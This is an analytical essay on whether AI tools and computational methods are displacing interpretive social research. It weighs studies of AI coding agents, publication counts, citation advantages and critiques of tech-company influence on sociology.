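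The argument that the researcher's own involvement is the purpose of interpretation applies even when models perform well. In the care study, the sociologist went on the morning round because the excuse puzzled her. If a model had immediately suggested "protecting the order of visits", she would have had the right code but less reason to go. She would have known less about Mrs Hale and had fewer good questions for the next worker. Reflexive thematic analysis also treats the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. Its findings are partly an account of how one person came to interpret the material, so she cannot delegate that interpretation.

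However, this argument supports a narrower rule than the one in the letter. It is a reason not to let a model do a researcher's reading for her, but not a reason to stop her from asking a model which passages contradict her after she has coded her interviews by hand. Many researchers also have assistants who code interviews, and they would have to end that practice if only a researcher's own reading counts. A defender of the rule could say that an assistant is another person with a point of view, who can argue with the researcher about a passage. That is a real difference, but the objection is then about who does the reading rather than whether the lead researcher does all of it.

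The harms would be a reason to avoid models in every phase, not just in reflexive research, since they would apply equally to a statistician who uses a model to write code. They also vary, since a small model on a laptop needs much less energy than a large commercial one.

Several replies accept part of the letter but reject the ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, endorses its concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but does not think they justify rejecting every use. She proposes asking who has authority over the analysis, and distinguishes AI-led from human-led analysis. This distinction may be hard to apply. If a model generates 30 themes and a researcher keeps 25, the researcher has made every decision, but only about themes the model generated.

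In *Beyond Binary Positions*, S. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) warn that rejecting generative AI outright could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also opposes categorical rejection. Ibrahim and colleagues add that "generative AI" covers many different models, so an objection to ChatGPT does not necessarily apply to all of them.

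In the harshest reply, a Times Higher Education article, James Goh says that the claim about meaning contradicts what researchers find when they use the tools carefully. Goh founded an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has an interest in the outcome. He also charges that the signatories are defending an identity, but this does little to rebut the argument from involvement. A method can reasonably require a particular person to do the work, and it is not irrational for its users to care about doing that work themselves.

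### Using computation to find what needs interpreting

Some researchers leave the interpreting to people and use computers to decide where to look. In *For a situational analytics* (2020), Marres builds on the work of Adele Clarke, Friese's supervisor. While Clarke's students coded interviews line by line, she wrote down on a large sheet of paper everything in the situation that their codes had missed. This became situational analysis, in which researchers map all the people, objects, ideas and technologies that affect a situation.

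Marres thinks computational researchers tend to choose situations that follow a script, such as police stops, because repeated features are easier to count. Interpretive researchers are often more interested in moments when the script fails and people have to work out what is going on. She and her colleagues therefore examined whether YouTube videos of self-driving cars showed what happens when a new technology disrupts life on the street.

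They began by watching 15 videos together and writing what mattered in each on sticky notes. Company demonstrations showed the most of the surroundings, including cyclists and named streets, but everything looked scripted. Amateur test drives showed very little besides the car's performance, and one viewer summed them up as "talking to self, in the fog". In videos by bystanders, people on the pavement often didn't notice the car.

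The group then listed words for different kinds of video and for features such as traffic lights, and counted how often these words appeared in the descriptions of about 4,000 videos. Descriptions of "test" videos mentioned a wider range of street features than descriptions of "demo" videos did. Marres tentatively concluded that test videos were better at placing the technology in its surroundings.

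This seems to conflict with the videos the group watched, in which the demonstrations showed more of the street than the amateur tests did. The "test" category may have included other kinds of video, and a driver may mention a crossing in the description without filming it. Someone would have to watch more of the videos to find out.

Marres also acknowledges that Twitter users helped decide what the study was about, because the group had found the 4,000 videos through links on Twitter. Some videos existed mainly to attract viewers, including one about putting on make-up while the car drove itself. Marres considers the platform's influence part of the situation, whereas a researcher who wanted clean data might discard such a video. She admits, though, that the word counts could not show in enough detail how this influence worked.

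Geertz ridiculed the idea of an "ethnographic algorithm", a set of rules that would let an outsider pass for a native. In *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Knudsen and Jacomy (2022) use a computer's mistakes to explore whether a program that fails to pass could still help with thick description by showing where meaning is hard to read.

Researchers collected 175,000 comments from public Danish Facebook pages, each by someone who had also reacted to the post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". They balanced the five reactions, so a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. They trained a neural network on four fifths of the comments and used it to predict the reactions that went with the rest. Ethnographers in the researchers' laboratory did the same task as a game on a home-made arcade machine, which showed them plain text without names, pictures or the surrounding discussion.

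The network was right 51 per cent of the time and the ethnographers 52 per cent. The ethnographers made only 188 guesses, so their score has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Both mistook "sad" for "angry" in 22 per cent of cases and almost never confused "love" with "angry". The ethnographers were better at recognising "love", partly because they guessed it often, and the network was better at recognising "wow".

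Munk and colleagues then compared five randomly chosen comments that the network had guessed correctly with five randomly chosen ones that it had got wrong. The correct guesses included an angry remark about a burglary at a clubhouse. One of the wrong guesses was for a comment by someone who would "definitely" run through a pile of autumn leaves because of the fabulous sound. The network predicted "love", but the person had chosen "haha", perhaps out of embarrassment at sounding childish. Another person reacted with "haha" to the news that a driver had died after a crash. Munk and colleagues thought this looked like morbid humour, and they propose that ethnographers start with puzzles like these.

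The idea is attractive because it does not require anyone to understand how the network works. But the network can get an unambiguous comment wrong, because it ignored the order of words or because the person who laughed at a death may have pressed the wrong button. About half of the 35,000 test comments would count as failures, which is far too many to study closely. When Munk and colleagues judged how much interpretation each comment needed, they also knew which ones the network had got wrong. A fairer test would mix the comments, hide the results and ask other ethnographers to pick the ones worth studying.

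A current language model would probably interpret more of the jokes correctly and leave a more manageable list of failures to read. But it would not solve the opposite problem, that a correct guess can hide something interesting. One of the five comments that Munk and colleagues considered clear was a reply to a charity that asked people to pay for a live chicken for a poor family. The writer asked how many "chickens" end up as administration costs or fat salaries for managers. The network correctly guessed "angry", but an ethnographer studying why people distrust charities might want to begin with the quotation marks the writer put around "chickens".

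## Whether interpretive research is being displaced

Computational research could displace interpretive research whether or not computers are good at working out what people mean. Many critics of computational social science believe this is already happening, but they rarely give figures.

### What would count as crowding out

Suppose sociology journals published 1,000 articles in 2010, of which 400 were interpretive, and 2,000 in 2025, of which 500 were interpretive. The interpretive share fell from 40 to 25 per cent, but the number of interpretive articles rose by a quarter. The falling share may give a young ethnographer looking for a job reason to worry, although readers who like ethnographies have more to choose from. Neither figure shows that computational research caused the change. Most of the other articles may be survey analyses, and ethnographers might have published no more without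 computational research.

Evidence of displacement would have to show computational work taking the place of interpretive work. A department might replace a retiring ethnographer with a data scientist, for example, or a doctoral programme might drop its interviewing course to make room for programming. Grant records could show whether a funder had moved money from fieldwork to platform data. A change in the questions researchers ask would be the hardest to detect. A researcher who uses phone records to study friendship because she already has them may never think of living among the people involved, so there will be no rejected proposal to count.

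### Counts of articles

Abstracts of 8,737 articles in general sociology journals show only a marginal increase in quantitative research between 1995 and 2017, when computational social science took shape. Method was correlated with topic, so the increase may partly reflect changes in what sociologists chose to study.

Academic Analytics' *The quantification of the social sciences* describes a clearer trend across several disciplines. The company, which sells data on academics' output, reports that quantitative studies are growing faster than qualitative and mixed-method studies, which "continue to thrive". This resembles the invented example, because their share is falling but their number is not. The article suggests that bigger research teams, funding for projects with large datasets, and evaluation based on journal articles partly explain the trend, but it describes a wholesale shift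 away from qualitative methods as unlikely.

Such counts are a poor measure of crowding out. "Quantitative" covers both a regression on a survey of 1,500 people and a model trained on millions of messages, and coders often treat any article without statistics as qualitative. These studies also tend to sample elite general journals, in which many sociologists never publish. Interpretive researchers also often write books. *A citation analysis of the quantitative/qualitative methods debate's reflection in sociology research* (2004) found that qualitative articles were more likely to cite books than journal articles, while the reverse was true of quantitative ones. If universities reward articles over books, some ethnographers will split their books into articles, and article counts would then show interpretive research growing.

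Counts of computational articles can include work that isn't computational. Argyle and colleagues found a surge in social science publications that mention AI, from fewer than 20 a year before 1990, but a search like theirs also picks up articles that criticise AI or study its users ethnographically. More articles also don't necessarily mean more influence, and Pardo-Guerra thinks machine learning has hardly changed sociology's established theories.

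The data are also old. *Sociology and science*, which addresses the charge that quantitative research is displacing other approaches, examines articles only up to 2010. Participants in the current debate cite no comparable series for political science or anthropology, and no figures on grants, posts or doctoral training by method. Without these, we can only ask how displacement might happen and whether there is evidence for each mechanism.

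### Speed and cost

Computational research has become much cheaper, but fieldwork has not. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave language models 40 statistical programming tasks. Chatbots that only wrote the code succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for agents that could also run and revise it. Each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model.

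Engzell and Wilmers (2026), in *The Paper Factory*, built a team of AI agents that can produce a complete quantitative social science paper from one prompt. Researchers first have to write down the rules of thumb they use in data analysis, which the agents then follow. Engzell and Wilmers expect this to make it easier to try risky ideas and check results. They also worry about the papers' quality and whether scientific institutions can cope, and they want norms that make the use of such tools visible and auditable.

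AI agents cannot speed up the care worker's morning round with Mrs Hale, so an ethnographer cannot observe it any faster. Suppose the ethnographer writes one paper a year and her quantitative colleague writes two. If agents allow him to write six, her share of their joint output falls from a third to a seventh, although she works as hard and as well as before. A university that hires and promotes by counting papers would have a reason to prefer researchers like him.

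The evidence that displacement has begun is mixed. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. While 81 per cent had used AI in their research, only 20 per cent regularly used coding agents, ranging from 39 per cent of economists to 4 per cent of education researchers. Over the previous six months, regular users had posted about 75 per cent more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had also applied for more grants but had not submitted more papers to journals.

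Anthropic sells a coding agent and recruited people by offering them access to it. The survey report acknowledges that early adopters may have been more productive to begin with. Adoption has probably risen since March. But the survey left out ethnographers, so it cannot show whether they lost anything. They would probably notice the pressure first in grants, because more applications would be competing for the same money.

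The advantage in speed is also smaller than it looks, because someone has to check the results. *The 100x Research Institution* describes an agent that extended a published study of voting by mail in less than an hour. The agent correctly dated the change in voting rules for 29 of 30 California counties, and its figures correlated above .999 with hand-collected ones. But it missed some races, and a trained researcher needed several days to verify the work. Galiani and colleagues found that agents removed almost all the failures where a program visibly breaks down, but only about half of those where it runs and returns a wrong number.

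### Citations and careers

Computational methods could also draw people away from interpretive work by helping their careers. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 of these, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who did not, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

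The study covers biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues deliberately excluded sociology, political science, psychology, economics and history, so the study is at most indirect evidence about social research.

Some of the gap may also arise because Hao and colleagues, in their analysis of careers, classed scientists as AI users if they had published at least one paper that used AI. Suppose that every paper has a 2 per cent chance of using AI. Someone with five papers then has a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of counting as an AI user, and someone with 50 papers has a 64 per cent chance. AI users would look more productive even if AI had no effect on their output. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage in papers and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they could not fully establish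 cause and effect.

*The Human Element in Social Science Research* points out that academics already steered young scholars away from risky or time-consuming projects before AI tools spread, because universities reward the number of publications. A year of fieldwork among care workers is one such project. If ethnography loses recruits, the cause may therefore be the older habit of counting papers, which quick computational work makes worse.

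### Monocultures of knowing

Interpretive research could also decline without anyone deciding against it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), an anthropologist and a psychologist, explain how in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI. An Oracle reads and summarises the literature, a Surrogate stands in for the people or things under study, a Quant analyses data too large or complex for humans, and an Arbiter judges papers and proposals. These roles appeal to scientists because they seem to offer more output and less bias.

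Messeri and Crockett think scientists who trust AI in these roles may overestimate how much they understand. For instance, a sociologist whose model predicts friendship from phone records may wrongly think she knows why people become friends, which is an illusion of explanatory depth. She may also think she has considered every question worth asking about friendship, when she has considered only those her tools can answer. This is an illusion of exploratory breadth. If she thinks the model is neutral, she has an illusion of objectivity, because the model reflects the viewpoints of its developers and those in its training data.

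When many researchers share these illusions, they create what Messeri and Crockett call a scientific monoculture. It can favour one way of asking questions and judging when an answer is good enough (a monoculture of knowing) or one social standpoint (a monoculture of knowers). A monoculture of knowing can displace an ethnography of friendship without anyone rejecting it, because fewer people notice what an ethnographer could still find out. Better models would not necessarily help, since people may trust them more.

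Messeri and Crockett rely partly on experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seemed objective or difficult. They infer that scientists are especially likely to trust it, but they did not measure what scientists believe they understand.

Hao and colleagues come closest to a large test of the monoculture. They embedded each paper, drew batches of papers that did and did not use AI, and measured the range of topics in each batch. The range was 4.63 per cent smaller in the AI batches. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful.

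Hao and colleagues write that AI "shrinks" the range of topics in science, but this comparison doesn't establish that. If 990 papers are spread across a field and ten new ones that use AI are all on the same topic, the field still covers as many topics as before. The range has shrunk only if the scientists who wrote those ten papers would otherwise have worked on other topics, which may well be true but can't be determined by comparing the two sets of papers.

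Hill and Stein (2026), by contrast, found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, led scientists towards neglected subjects. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins with known structures. Laboratories continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, using the predictions to help.

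The two findings are compatible because AlphaFold supplies information where there was none, whereas many AI methods need plenty of existing data. Social scientists have tools of both kinds. Cheap transcription could make it easier to interview people nobody has studied, while simulated respondents tend to be least accurate for such people. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) similarly concludes that theory alone is not enough to determine whether AI makes science more or less creative.

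Neither study tested the illusions themselves. A researcher could test for them by asking sociologists to list the open questions about friendship, giving half of them an AI tool, and checking later whether that half asked a narrower range of questions without noticing. Anthropic's survey offers a little evidence that researchers are not easily fooled. Seven in ten respondents were more optimistic about AI's effect on the number of publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole.

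### Funders, universities and governments

Funders may prefer projects with large datasets because these projects promise results about millions of people. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, adds that social scientists are turning to technology companies as public money becomes scarce. This gives them a reason to choose questions that automated tools can answer and that companies welcome. The argument is plausible, and it comes from someone who uses and values machine learning. But Crockett does not estimate how much money is involved or what it would otherwise have funded. In the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that funding priorities were almost unrelated to where scientists used AI.

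Universities also want to save money. According to Marres, they hear about chatbots mainly as a way to automate administration. Those savings could in principle pay for fieldwork, so automating administration does not by itself threaten interpretive research. A shift to smaller research teams might. In the natural sciences, teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams. If universities cut the jobs in which young sociologists learn to interview people, they would lose future ethnographers even if every department stayed open. There is no evidence yet on whether universities are cutting these jobs.

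Interpretive researchers also complain that governments and firms listen mainly to people who offer numbers. Duck of Minerva's *A Gilded Age of Social Science* (2021) makes this complaint about the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials concentrated on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. One of its examples is a survey of about 1,500 adults that used an 11-question scale and concluded that loneliness had hardly increased. The blog post objects that such scales capture individual hardship only crudely.

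That is true, but interviews with a few isolated people could not have shown whether loneliness had increased across a country. The post is more persuasive about subjects, such as civil liberties, that officials neglected because they are hard to count. It also acknowledges that quantitative social science saved lives. The post is limited as evidence of displacement, because a government may ignore ethnographers in an emergency while universities continue to employ them.

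### Computational social science and digital capitalism

Some sociologists think the debate about methods overlooks the larger question of whose interests computational research serves. Törnberg and Uitermark (2021), in *For a heterodox computational social science*, compare the field to neoclassical economics, the standard theory of markets. In their view, neoliberal politicians took what they needed from that theory to justify their policies. Technology companies, they say, now do the same with computational social science, which gives them trained staff, methods and the reassuring idea that society is a self-organising system that data can capture.

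Their argument depends on the claim that companies pay for records of people's behaviour because they believe the records will help them predict and control it. Researchers strengthen that belief when they treat the records as natural traces of social life, even though platforms designed them for profit. Törnberg and Uitermark note that leading researchers have worked for Microsoft and Google, and that Watts once complained that Microsoft's chief executive could find no definitive answer in the literature on how best to reorganise the company.

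But computational social scientists have also produced some of the best evidence against the belief that data can predict what people will do. Lazer and his colleagues showed how badly Google Flu Trends had failed, and the Fragile Families Challenge showed that even thousands of variables predict a child's life poorly. Törnberg and Uitermark's comparison therefore fits the field's manifestos better than its findings, though they say they are describing a dominant current and not everyone in the field.

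As a remedy, they want researchers to keep using computational methods, but to support interpretation and to criticise the platforms, and they cite Laura Nelson's computational grounded theory as a model. They also mention that scholars who disliked computational social science founded their own fields, including digital sociology and critical data studies. This is some evidence against displacement, since the growth of computational research gave its critics new things to study.

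Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, argue that AI is more an infrastructure that a few private owners control than a research method. Sociologists already depend on it when they search for literature, submit papers to journals or undergo research assessment. Gane and Burrows trace the politics of some of AI's owners to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book in which James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg looked forward to rich people escaping the control of democratic states. Peter Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir, has called it the most influential book he has read. Palantir has a contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million.

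Gane and Burrows describe their method as "affinity-tracing rather than causal demonstration", and the affinity is not always clear. In a 2020 preface to the book, Thiel called AI centralising and even communist, and contrasted it with the cryptocurrencies he preferred. Gane and Burrows dismiss this as a provocation because Thiel has profited greatly from AI. That may be right, but if both praise for AI and attacks on it fit the theory, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

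The essay also does not show that interpretive research has shrunk. A sociologist who runs an open model on her own computer to find passages in her interviews depends much less on Thiel or anyone like him. Burrows and Mike Savage warned in 2007 that commercial data would erode sociologists' authority in empirical research, and *Sociology beyond computation?* (2026) reports that many authors have since made similar claims about data science. These warnings go back almost 20 years, but apparently no one has counted the jobs to check them.

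### Fieldwork when papers are cheap

Fieldwork could become more valuable as quantitative papers become easier to produce. If anyone with a public dataset can produce a competent paper in a day, each new one adds little, while observations that nobody else has made become relatively scarce. A political scientist who uses machine learning to study texts writes in the APSA MENA Newsletter (2026) that when algorithms can do the "objective" work, "what is left is interpretive inference". This writer would trust AI agents to design a statistical study long before trusting them to explain how people find meaning in what they write.

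That prediction may fail if models become good at interpretation. But access to people is a separate advantage. Even an agent that could interpret the care worker's excuse perfectly would need someone to go and hear it. Researchers could use interviewing software for part of this work, as Park and colleagues did, though it would not have seen that Mrs Hale could not get out of bed.

AI has also given ethnographers new subjects. Alondra Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, discusses Sarah Brayne's ethnography of the Los Angeles police, which found that predictive systems extended surveillance of marginalised communities and made the officers who used them less accountable. The systems' accuracy scores could not have shown these effects. Other researchers combine interpretive and computational methods, including a sociologist who writes in *Contexts* about nearly two decades of using computers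 to organise qualitative research. The 419 researchers who supported the open letter against generative AI are evidence that interpretive research still has a large and organised following.

However, an ethnographer's year of observations may be more valuable to science than a colleague's six papers and still count for less when they apply for the same post. Crockett therefore wants social scientists to argue for continued investment in ethnography and other qualitative work. Job advertisements often state which methods a department wants, so counting them would be a good way to check whether universities are making that investment, but neither side in the debate cites such a count.
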